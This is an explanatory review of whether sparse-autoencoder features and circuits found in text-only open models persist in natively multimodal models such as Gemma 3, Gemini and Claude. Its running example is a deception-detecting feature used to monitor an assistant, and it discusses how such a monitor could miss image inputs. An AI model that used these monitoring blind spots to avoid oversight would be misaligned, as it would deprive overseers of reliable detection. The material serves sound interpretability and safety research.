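# Do interpretability findings from text-only open models hold in natively multimodal models?

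## Text-only, vision-adapted and natively multimodal models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers look for quantities inside a trained model that represent recognisable concepts, then test whether changing them changes the model's output. This requires access to the model's weights, so researchers outside the large AI companies use open models, whose developers publish the weights. Much of this research is on open text-only models. The leading proprietary models also take images, and some, including Google's Gemini, were trained on images during pretraining, the long first phase of training.

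Suppose a researcher studying Gemma 2, an open text-only model from Google, finds an internal signal that rises whenever a passage describes one person deceiving another. A company would like to use such a signal to flag deception in a proprietary assistant that also accepts screenshots, scanned letters and photographs. Nobody outside the developer can check directly whether the assistant has the signal. The finding's usefulness there depends on how far results from text-only models carry over to models that handle images.

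### Features, circuits and steering

These models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector (a list of thousands of numbers), and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at each token position and adds its result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer.

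A feature is a direction in activation space that represents an interpretable concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, explains the two hypotheses behind this idea. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a single coordinate of an activation vector will rarely mean anything by itself, so researchers need a tool to find the directions that do.

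The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features out of a large set. For an activation vector $x$, Templeton and colleagues write the reconstruction as

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

where $F$ is the number of features, $W^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. The coefficient $f_i(x)$ measures how active the feature is. The autoencoder computes it as $f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i)$, where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Training minimises the average of

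$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|_2$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to each active feature's strength, scaled by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of the feature's direction because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening the direction to compensate.

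An autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. The largest dictionary in the Claude study had about 34 million features, about 65% of which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Because dictionaries are incomplete, a feature found in one model may seem to be missing from another only because the second model's dictionary missed it.

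A feature can be active whenever a concept is present and still have no effect on the output. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means changing the feature's activation during a run and observing how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum activation, the model began producing replies that identified it as the bridge.

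A circuit is the subset of attention heads and neurons that together carry out a given task. An attention head moves information from one token position to another, and a neuron is a single unit in the part of a layer that processes each position separately. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest set of components that preserves more than 80% of the model's performance on the task when they overwrite the rest with activations from a different prompt. A circuit is probably harder to carry over to a second model than a feature is, because it specifies which components perform the task, and another model could perform the same task with different ones.

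### One photograph in three designs

Take a photograph of a dog on grass, together with the question "What animal is this?"

In a vision-adapted model, a text-only language model came first and developers later gave it an image encoder. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, describe this as the blueprint behind most multimodal language models: developers pretrain the encoder and the language model separately, join them with a connector, and then train either the connector alone or some or all of the language model's weights as well. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, give a compact formal account. The encoder $E$ turns the photograph $x$ into $n$ vectors, $V = E(x)$, each for one patch of the picture. A projector $P$, which is a small network, maps each of those vectors to the width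 that the language model uses for its word vectors, $Z = P(V)$. The language model $f$ then computes the probability of an answer $a$ from the projected patches followed by the question $q$:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z;\, \text{emb}(q)])$$

The dog therefore reaches the language model as a sequence of vectors, called image tokens, in positions where word vectors would otherwise go. An image token need not match the vector of any word, and at the input, image tokens lie in a different region from text tokens. Lee and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.02 between the average image token and the average text token at the input, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Their language model was GLM-5.2, with 743 billion parameters, and their encoder had about 400 million. They trained only the projector, which had 50 million parameters, so GLM-5.2's weights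 were the same as in the text-only model. Lee and colleagues note that most current vision-language models are instead made by updating the encoder and the language model together.

A natively multimodal model that keeps a pretrained image encoder processes the photograph in much the same way. The 31-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has a 550-million-parameter encoder that divides the picture into patches 16 pixels on a side and passes on at most 1,120 vectors. The encoder's weights stay frozen during pretraining. The model's layout resembles that of GLM-5.2 with its adapter, but its language model had images in its pretraining data and so learned to use image tokens in the same phase in which it learned to use words.

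In early fusion, one transformer processes image and text tokens together from its first layer, without a separate vision encoder. Chameleon and Emu3 use the strict form, in which a tokenizer replaces each part of an image with a token from a fixed list, and the transformer learns to predict the next image token as well as the next text token.

A looser form of early fusion uses continuous patches instead of symbols. Gemma 4 12B, from the same family as the 31-billion-parameter model, divides an image into squares 48 pixels on a side (256 squares for a 768 by 768 pixel image) and maps each one into the language model's token space with a single matrix multiplication. This step has 35 million parameters and replaces the whole encoder.

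Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B each of 797 photographs with no caption, with a matching caption and with captions from other photographs. The text came before the image, so it could have affected the image tokens from the first layer. However, the image tokens' representations were nearly the same whatever the text was up to layer 12 of 48, and only began to depend on it after that. The researchers conclude that the early layers act as an "implicit encoder". The absence of a separate image encoder is therefore weak evidence about where a model combines images and text.

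### Who counts as "native"

Researchers and developers mean different things by "native", so what it means to say that a finding holds "in natively multimodal models" depends on the definition.

Under the strictest definition, from *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024), a native model is trained from scratch on both text and images, uses neither a pretrained language model nor an image encoder already aligned with text, and can generate images as well as text. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) also requires training from scratch on all modalities at once, with no pretrained language model or vision encoder, but its models output only text. It doesn't limit the term to early-fusion models, and some of its native models have a separate image encoder trained from scratch along with the rest of the model.

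Google DeepMind's usage is much wider. Its Gemma 4 report applies "natively multimodal" to the whole family, frozen encoders included.

Descriptions of Gemma 3, the previous generation, are consistent but can be confusing, because some refer to how its parts connect and others to how its language model was trained. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, treat it as an adapter-based model, in the same class as a text model with vision added. Nikankin and colleagues also list it under the "adapter" architecture, but note that its decoder (the language model part) was pretrained from scratch on visual prompts, whereas the decoder of Qwen2-VL started from the weights of a text-only model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) introduces it as "a multimodal addition to the Gemma family".

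| Model | Language model first trained on text alone? | How images enter | Output | Native for Serra and colleagues? | Native for Shukor and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 with adapter | Yes | Pretrained encoder and projector | Text | No | No |
| Gemma 3 | No | Pretrained encoder | Text | No | No |
| Gemma 4 12B | No | Linear map of pixel patches | Text | No | Yes |
| Chameleon | No | Discrete image tokens | Text and images | Yes | Depends on whether its image tokenizer counts as an encoder |

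The second column matters most for whether findings transfer. If a language model began as a text-only model, researchers can compare its features with those of the original. They can't do this for a model that learned from images and text together, because it has no text-only predecessor. From here on, "natively multimodal" therefore means a model trained on images and text together from the start of pretraining, with or without a separately pretrained image encoder. Gemma 3 meets this definition, but GLM-5.2 with its adapter does not.

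### What the developers disclose

The main document on Gemini is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which describes a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer (one that sends each token through only some of its parameters) with "native multimodal support for text, vision, and audio inputs". According to the card, the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, its pretraining data included images, audio and video, and it outputs text. Gemini 3 Pro is therefore unlikely to be an older text-only model with vision added later.

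The Gemini 3 Pro model card does not specify whether there is a separate image encoder, whether image tokens are discrete or continuous, at what stage of pretraining images were introduced, or how large the model is. Harwath and colleagues list Gemini among the models with parallel encoders for sound and pictures, but they cite a Google report from 2023, and the design may have changed since. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the card for the next model in the series, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture.

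Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) describes an image-generating model based on Gemini 3 Pro. This complicates Serra and colleagues' definition, which requires image output, because Gemini 3 Pro outputs only text and fails it, while the image model built on it might pass.

Templeton and colleagues leave out the size of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on some of their plots because, they write, the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They tested features on images, so the model accepts them, but this alone doesn't establish whether images pass through an encoder before reaching the language model, or when in training they were introduced.

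The same caution applies to OpenAI's GPT models. Harwath and colleagues describe ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as models that "natively process" text along with audio and images, but "natively" there refers to the inputs a user can provide. It doesn't show which of the three designs a GPT or Claude model uses. Anyone arguing that an open model resembles one of these systems internally will need more evidence than that both are called native.

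### Persistence and cross-modal response

When the company's assistant processes typed text, the deception alarm works only if the feature from the text-only model also exists in the multimodal one. This requires persistence, which means that a feature or circuit of a text-only model recurs in a multimodal model when it processes text. When the assistant processes a photograph or a scanned letter, the alarm also requires cross-modal response, which means that a feature learned from text becomes active on an image of the same concept.

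In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, to the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and trained only a linear map between them. Each picture became 256 image tokens at the front of the sequence. Because they never altered the language model, it computes exactly the same activations as before when given the same text and no picture. Its text features therefore persist, and the dictionaries Google had already published for Gemma 2 still fit.

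Then they applied those dictionaries to the image tokens. For each of 1,000 examples, they removed features that fire on almost anything, took the three most strongly active features that remained, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. They also measured how well the dictionaries reconstructed the image tokens and how many features this took. All three measures settled only around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the features worked on text but mostly failed to describe the image. An alarm built on a feature from layer 8 would behave as expected on typed text but could easily miss a picture of the same thing.

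It is still disputed how general the failure is. Wybitul and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from words to images, on Gemma 3. They took the activation for a word such as "Jupiter" and optimised an image until its activation at the same layer pointed in the same direction. As early as layer 1, GPT-5 could identify the images for more than half of the animal concepts when told the category. This is good evidence of some shared structure in early layers. But Gemma 3 is a different model, and its language part had trained on images. Also, finding an image that matches a word's direction does not show that the features in a text dictionary will fire on an ordinary photograph.

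Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text activations from Claude 3 Sonnet and found features that also became active on relevant images. This shows that features within one model can respond to both text and images, but not whether findings from a text-only model hold in a multimodal one, because the study did not compare Sonnet with a text-only model.

Persistence is also harder to establish in some designs than in others. If the language model is frozen, persistence is guaranteed for text-only input, but when the input includes an image, the text tokens after it can attend to the image, and their activations may shift. If developers train the language model further, its weights change, but it still started from the text-only model's coordinates, so researchers can start with the text-only model's feature dictionary and measure how far each feature has drifted. *Towards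 Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes this approach with a Llama 3.1 model adapted to images. It compares features only on text tokens, and finds that the alignment between old and new features is stable there.

A natively multimodal model does not start from a text-only model, so its directions have no fixed relation to those of any text-only model. For example, there is no reason to expect a feature to have the same direction in Gemma 3 as in Gemma 2. Researchers can still ask whether both models have a feature for deception, but they have to match the two features by what activates them and how steering with them changes the output.

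## Claude: features learned from text that respond to images

The idea that features learned from text can also describe how a model handles images goes back to Templeton and colleagues' May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic posted the study to a preprint server in May 2026, but the experiments date from 2024 and used the model released in March of that year.

The researchers trained the dictionaries on text, but Claude itself was not trained on text alone. Sonnet already accepted images when the researchers began, so it must have learned to process them during training.

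### Three dictionaries trained on text

Templeton and colleagues took activations from the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. They expected to find abstract features there, and because the residual stream is smaller than the layers of neurons, the autoencoders take less compute to train. The text they ran through the model resembled part of Sonnet's pretraining data. It included no images and none of the human-assistant dialogues Anthropic had used to fine-tune the model.

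They trained dictionaries of three sizes:

| Dictionary | Features | Share never active in ten million tokens | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

How often a concept appears in text strongly affects whether it gets its own feature. Templeton and colleagues checked this with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and found that larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all. They point out that several broader features together can still specify a concept that has no feature of its own.

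This could be a particular problem for images, because people see many things they seldom write about. For example, Sonnet might represent a brickwork pattern quite precisely when it processes a photograph, while a dictionary trained on text has no feature for it.

### Which pictures activated which features

The study's main examples are four features with simple interpretations. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, one to brain science, one to transit infrastructure (trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes) and one to tourist attractions such as the Eiffel Tower. Templeton and colleagues showed text and images that activated each feature weakly and strongly, and noted that each feature responded to relevant images.

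They chose the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and state that they did not sample them at random. They were more systematic with text, searching two large public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, for the passages that activated each feature most, and also taking random passages from each level of activation.

In a more informative test, the researchers ranked features by how active they were on an image of the Golden Gate Bridge. Some features were often strongly active on images regardless of what the images showed, so the researchers first discarded every feature that was also active on an image of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first. The next two respond, in text, to places in San Francisco and to San Francisco phone numbers, and the fourth responds to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

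Two computer security features also responded to images. A feature for unsafe code was active on images of people getting around security measures. A feature for backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) was active on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a USB drive inside, and advertisements for keyloggers (tools that secretly record what someone types).

These examples are more surprising than the bridge because a hidden camera looks nothing like a backdoor in a program. They share the idea of secret access. The advertisements are weaker evidence than the rest, since an advertisement for a keylogger probably has the word "keylogger" on it. The feature may have responded to the written word rather than the object pictured, though this explanation fits the jewellery less well.

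The text of the study names nine features that responded to images. Templeton and colleagues don't report how often a feature responds to images of its concept, or how often it responds to images of something else. The image of Taylor Swift is one negative example, but the researchers used it to select the features, so it can't independently test them.

The researchers also had trouble measuring how reliably features respond to text. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in every language. For images, the nearest equivalent is the single ranking described above.

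They also give no reconstruction error for images. This is a serious gap for anyone using the dictionary to monitor a model, because a dictionary can rank the right feature first and still leave most of an image's activation unexplained. Researchers, including Venhoff and colleagues with Gemma 2, have since measured this error on open models.

It is also unclear where in the sequence the features were active. When searching for features, Templeton and colleagues typically measured activity at the last token of a prompt. If they did this with images, and text followed the image, they measured a text token that had already attended to the image. A feature could be active at that token but not at the image tokens.

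Finally, the study contains no test of whether these features affect what Sonnet does with an image. The steering experiments all used text prompts.

In one of their text experiments, the researchers asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but it was only the 70th most active. Across two such prompts, how active a feature was had a correlation of about 0.12 with how much the output changed when the researchers switched it off. So the ranking for the bridge image shows which features were active, but Sonnet may rely on quite different ones to answer a question about it.

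### From nine features to a general claim

Templeton and colleagues write that "many features" are multimodal, meaning they respond to the same concept in text and images. Anthropic's public summary of the study goes further, describing features for cities, people, chemical elements, scientific fields and programming syntax as "multimodal and multilingual". It illustrates this with the Golden Gate Bridge feature and one image.

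Nine examples are too few to show how common such features are. The three dictionaries together have about 15 million features that were active at least once in the sample, and the researchers selected both the features and the images. They say they chose the four main examples for their straightforward interpretations and that these do not represent the dictionaries as a whole. They also tested random samples of features for interpretability, but on text.

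A comparable test for images would take a few hundred random features, collect images that match each feature's description and images that don't, and count the responses. Some features have no obvious matching image. A feature for Python function calls might respond to a screenshot of code, but that would again be text in a picture.

Weak activations are another difficulty. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score roughly 1,000 text activations of each main feature from 0 (irrelevant to the feature's description) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored well, but weaker ones scored lower. For example, the bridge feature seems to activate weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

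The researchers offer several possible explanations for why weak activations are less specific. Sonnet may use weak activation to represent low confidence or a related idea, the dictionary may separate concepts imperfectly, or directions that aren't quite perpendicular may interfere with one another. The researchers aren't very worried about this, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They also found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making reconstruction much worse.

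That solution may work less well for images. Suppose a company sets its deception alarm to go off when the feature's activation exceeds a threshold that works well on text. If images activate the feature less strongly than text does, the alarm can miss them. Lowering the threshold would catch more images, but the alarm would then also respond to activations in the range where the feature is unreliable even on text. Templeton and colleagues do not report how activation strengths on images and text compare.

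The dictionaries were trained only to reconstruct text activations with few features. If Sonnet's image activations bore no relation to its text activations, an image of the Golden Gate Bridge should have activated a largely arbitrary set of features. The largest dictionary has about 12 million features that are ever active, so the chance of the bridge feature being the most active would be tiny. The next three features also matched the image. It is hard to see how choosing favourable examples could have produced this match, though it can make the effect look more common than it is.

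I think, in short, that the reply succeeds for the existence claim and leaves the frequency open.

 

Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability can eventually serve as a "test set for safety", which requires a dictionary to keep working on inputs unlike those it was trained on. They describe image activations as "dramatically" different from the training data, and count the features' response to images as a very preliminary reason for optimism. They consider the lack of images in the training data a superficial limitation of the study.

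However, this reply concerns the dictionaries, and Sonnet itself had already learned from images when the researchers trained those dictionaries. Sonnet may have first learned a direction for the bridge from text and later learned to connect images to it, or training on images and text together may have shaped the direction from the beginning. The semantic hub hypothesis, which holds that models process different kinds of input through a shared space of concepts, is compatible with both explanations.

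Distinguishing them would require a version of Claude trained only on text, which the study lacks. A company with access to Sonnet's own dictionaries still has some reason to try them on images. But among safety-related features, Templeton and colleagues describe image responses only for the unsafe code and backdoor features, not for the many deception-related features they list.

### Faces drawn in text

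In Anthropic's October 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar examined how Claude represents drawings made of text. They used ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and SVG, a language that describes a drawing as a list of shapes with positions and colours. They removed any comments that could reveal what a drawing showed.

One feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 was active on prose about eyes in several languages. It was also active on the @ signs used as eyes in an ASCII face and the circles used as eyes in an SVG face.

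The feature depended on context. An @ sign alone did not activate it, but an @ sign below the top of a head did. In SVG code, a circle for the face had to come first. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face in the code, the feature stopped activating, because nothing the model had read by then identified the shapes as eyes.

The researchers found similar features in the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model before fine-tuning). Features for eyes, mouth and nose were active on the matching lines of code in an SVG drawing of a dog, and also on the ASCII face. The features could also activate on the wrong part of the drawing. After the researchers moved the curves that formed the mouth away from the eyes, the mouth feature was most active on the dog's red collar.

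In the code for a dog that a person had drawn, the nose came before the eyes, and no nose feature was active. When the researchers moved the nose after the eyes, a nose feature became active. Reordering shapes that don't overlap doesn't change the finished drawing, so the feature depended on the order of the code rather than the dog's appearance.

The researchers aren't entirely consistent about how much surface details matter. They describe the eye feature in Haiku 3.5 as sensitive to the colour of the circles, but later describe the features in both models as resilient to changes in colour and radius. They give no measurements that would resolve the inconsistency.

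In the steering experiment, the researchers gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. The mouth is a curve from (30, 60) to (70, 60) that bends towards (50, 80). SVG's y-coordinates increase downwards, so the middle of the curve sits below its ends, forming a smile. Without steering, the model produced much the same face with a slightly lower smile.

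The researchers steered negatively on a feature that normally makes the word "smile" more likely, and the new face had a frown. At about half the strength, the mouth was a straight line. Steering on the same feature also turned the smile in the ASCII face into a frown. Steering positively on a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

The researchers had found these features by looking for activity on ordinary sentences about smiles or cats, so a direction identified in prose changed the coordinates in a drawing. The 2024 image examples lack this kind of causal evidence. Features that promote a word also worked better for steering than features that respond to it, so a feature that detects a concept well may be a poor choice for controlling it.

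Tarng, Goel and Kauvar call these features "cross-modal", although ASCII art and SVG code reach Claude as ordinary text tokens, which a text-only model could also process. The experiments show that a feature for eyes can be abstract enough to cover words, characters and code, which makes it more plausible that the feature also responds to photographs. But a photograph reaches the language model in a different form, and the experiments did not test whether Claude maps it to the same direction. The results are examples without success rates, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

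### Anthropic's work in 2026

Anthropic does not seem to have followed these studies with a systematic test on real images as of early July 2026. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the interpretability team's news feed, lists six posts from April to 6 July 2026. Their subjects include emotion concepts, attention heads and translating activations into natural language, and image input does not appear in any of the titles or summaries. A one-line summary could easily leave out a small image experiment, so this is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

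Goel and Kauvar did return to the question of which features are useful for steering. With Nicholas Turner, they wrote a piece for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) whose title is its main finding, "Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior".

The closest result to an image test is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It uses a method called the Jacobian lens, which looks for the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at one position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and every later position $t'$. They average this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

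$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; t \le t'}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $L$ is the final layer.

Multiplying an activation by the matrix $J_\ell$ estimates the activation's effect on the final layer. The model's own output step then converts this estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If "face" has one of the highest scores, the activation tends to make the model more likely to produce that word.

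The researchers report that the lens shows Sonnet 4.5 "recognizing an image of a face". That could also describe a face drawn in ASCII characters, so it doesn't establish that the model was processing pixels. Even with a photograph, the result would not show that text-trained dictionary features respond to images, because the lens finds its directions differently. It assigns one to each token in the vocabulary, based on its effect on the output, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions by reconstructing activations.

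Outside Anthropic, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens* applies the method to real image tokens in LLaVA, an open vision-adapted model. Words for objects in the picture scored well above words for absent objects, even when the question named the absent object.

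## Why models might share concepts across modalities

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude that respond to the same concept in text and in images, but they don't explain why a model would have them. Researchers have proposed two general explanations. The semantic hub hypothesis holds that a single model places inputs with the same meaning near one another in its middle layers, whatever their form. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that separately trained models represent the world more and more alike as they improve.

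A semantic hub would explain cross-modal response. The Platonic hypothesis would also give a reason to expect persistence in models with no text-only predecessor.

### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, took the name from a theory of the brain in which one region combines information from sight, hearing and other sources. Their basic test compares an image $x$ with its own caption $c$ and an unrelated caption $u$. If $h$ is the model's activation at some layer, a hub should give

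$$\cos(h(x), h(c)) > \cos(h(x), h(u))$$

The researchers ran 1,000 captioned photographs through LLaVA, an open vision-adapted model, and Chameleon. In both models, the representations of images were more similar to those of their own captions than to those of other captions. They ran the same test on SALMONN, an open model that accepts audio and text, using 1,000 ten-second recordings with labels such as "duck quacking". Matching recordings and labels were again more similar than mismatched ones in the intermediate layers. The researchers report the sizes of these differences only in plots.

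The test compares an image's similarity to its own caption with its similarity to other captions, because cosine similarities between long vectors are hard to interpret by themselves. An image with similarities of 0.03 to its own caption and 0.01 to the others would pass. Chameleon can therefore pass even though its image and text representations are nearly perpendicular.

To find out what an image token represents, Wu and colleagues used the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens. It applies the model's final output step directly to an activation from an earlier layer:

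$$p(\text{token} \mid h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(O\, h_\ell)$$

Here $O$ is the matrix that turns the last layer's activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images. At the best intermediate layers, the top-scoring token for an image patch was the right colour word just over 20% of the time. That is far above chance for a whole vocabulary, but low for images that are about as easy as possible. The prompt asked about the image's colour before showing the image, so the image tokens could attend to the word "color", which may have raised that percentage.

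A model could have such similarities without using them, so the researchers also intervened on the activations. For images, they did this in Chameleon but not LLaVA. They showed Chameleon an image containing two colours and asked it to name them. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the activations at one colour's patches with the output vector for a new colour word minus the vector for the old one. They counted a success only if Chameleon named both the new colour and the unchanged one. At the best starting layer, this happened in more than 80% of 48 cases.

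This is good evidence that Chameleon can use a word's direction when it appears at an image position, but weaker evidence that Chameleon puts such directions there itself. Wu and colleagues compared patches of ordinary photographs with the names of the objects in them. Chameleon's patches matched the right name better than a random one at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. LLaVA's patches matched much better.

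The researchers played animal sounds to SALMONN and asked whether the animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they added the output vector for another animal's name and subtracted the one for the real animal's name. The model's answer moved towards the correct answer for the new animal, and moved further as they increased the strength of this change. Since the name itself isn't the answer, SALMONN had to use information about the animal.

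LLaVA may inherit its hub from its text-only base model, because text-only models already have something like a hub. When Llama-3 reads Chinese, for example, the logit lens favours the English translation of the next word over the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. Training an adapter on top of such a model could simply teach the adapter to place images near existing representations of words. That would favour the transfer of text-only findings to vision-adapted models, because the images would adapt to existing text features, but it would be little evidence about models that learned from text and images at once.

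### Do separately trained models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that images and text are both records of the same world, so a model that learns either well enough will end up representing that world. It gives three reasons to expect larger models to converge on similar representations: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, large models are better at finding the best representation, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions.

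They also prove a version of this for an idealised learner that distinguishes observations that occur together from random pairs. Its best representation $f$ satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

where $P$ is the probability of observing the two close together and $c$ is a constant. The right-hand side depends only on how often events occur together. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, the image learner and the text learner must end up with the same inner products.

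Real captions leave things out, so the researchers measured how closely actual models agree. They gave a set of images to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each pair, they found the $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. The alignment score is that count divided by $k$, averaged over all pairs.

Suppose there are five captioned photographs and $k = 2$:

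| Photograph | Nearest two by image | Nearest two by caption | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | sheep, wolf | wolf, cat | 0.5 |
| Sheep on grass | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf in snow | dog, sheep | dog, cat | 0.5 |
| Cat on sofa | empty sofa, dog | empty sofa, dog | 1 |
| Empty sofa | cat, sheep | cat, dog | 0.5 |

The score is 0.7. This sounds high, but each photograph has only four possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average.

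Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia and $k = 10$, which gives a chance score of about 0.01. Better language models generally aligned better with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, which means the best-aligned pair of models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours on average. They left open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

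### What the score measures

Some follow-up work supported the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models share semantic structure that also reflects human judgements. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objected that most of the evidence was observational and compared models only coarsely, and that the real difficulty lay in fine distinctions that depend on context.

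*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Wider models have more dimensions in which chance similarities can add up. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so deeper models have more chances at a high score because they have more pairs to compare.

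To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores. Most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare all the similarities in a dataset at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. They therefore propose that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

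A preregistered re-measurement, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), casts doubt on part of this. It reports that in the earlier study, the correlation between a language model's rank and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. In its own measurements over 136 pairs of models, the correlation fell only from 0.49 to 0.43. Within single families of models, such as BLOOMZ, it did find the loss that Gröger and colleagues reported. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on which models researchers compare.

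The more serious problem for transfer is that the score is coarse. In the example above, a dog's nearest neighbours included a wolf because there were no other dogs. With thousands of dogs in the set, the nearest neighbours might be dogs in the same pose for the vision model and dogs of the same breed for the language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the set from 1,024 items to 15 million while keeping $k$ at 10. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that handle the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

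When Koepke and colleagues scaled $k$ to always cover 1% of the items, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the set grew. The models form similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. The deception alarm would have to distinguish honest letters from deceptive ones that can look almost the same, and these results give little reason to expect agreement on that distinction.

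Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer align better with vision as they improve on reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace much of this to the captions. The correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its alignment was 0.46 on the original Wikipedia data and 0.66 on a dataset with careful, detailed captions. It was still 0.59 when the researchers shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Alignment didn't correlate significantly with performance on a mathematics test.

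This supports the trend but not the claim of fine-grained agreement, because Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs and $k = 10$. Their best score on the Wikipedia data was 0.143. With better captions, separately trained models scored above 0.3, more than CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Two models of the same modality reached about 0.5.

Testing whether findings persist means comparing models within one modality, so the scores of around 0.5 are a better guide than the much lower scores between vision and language. They are still indirect evidence, because these studies were not designed to compare text-only models with natively multimodal ones.

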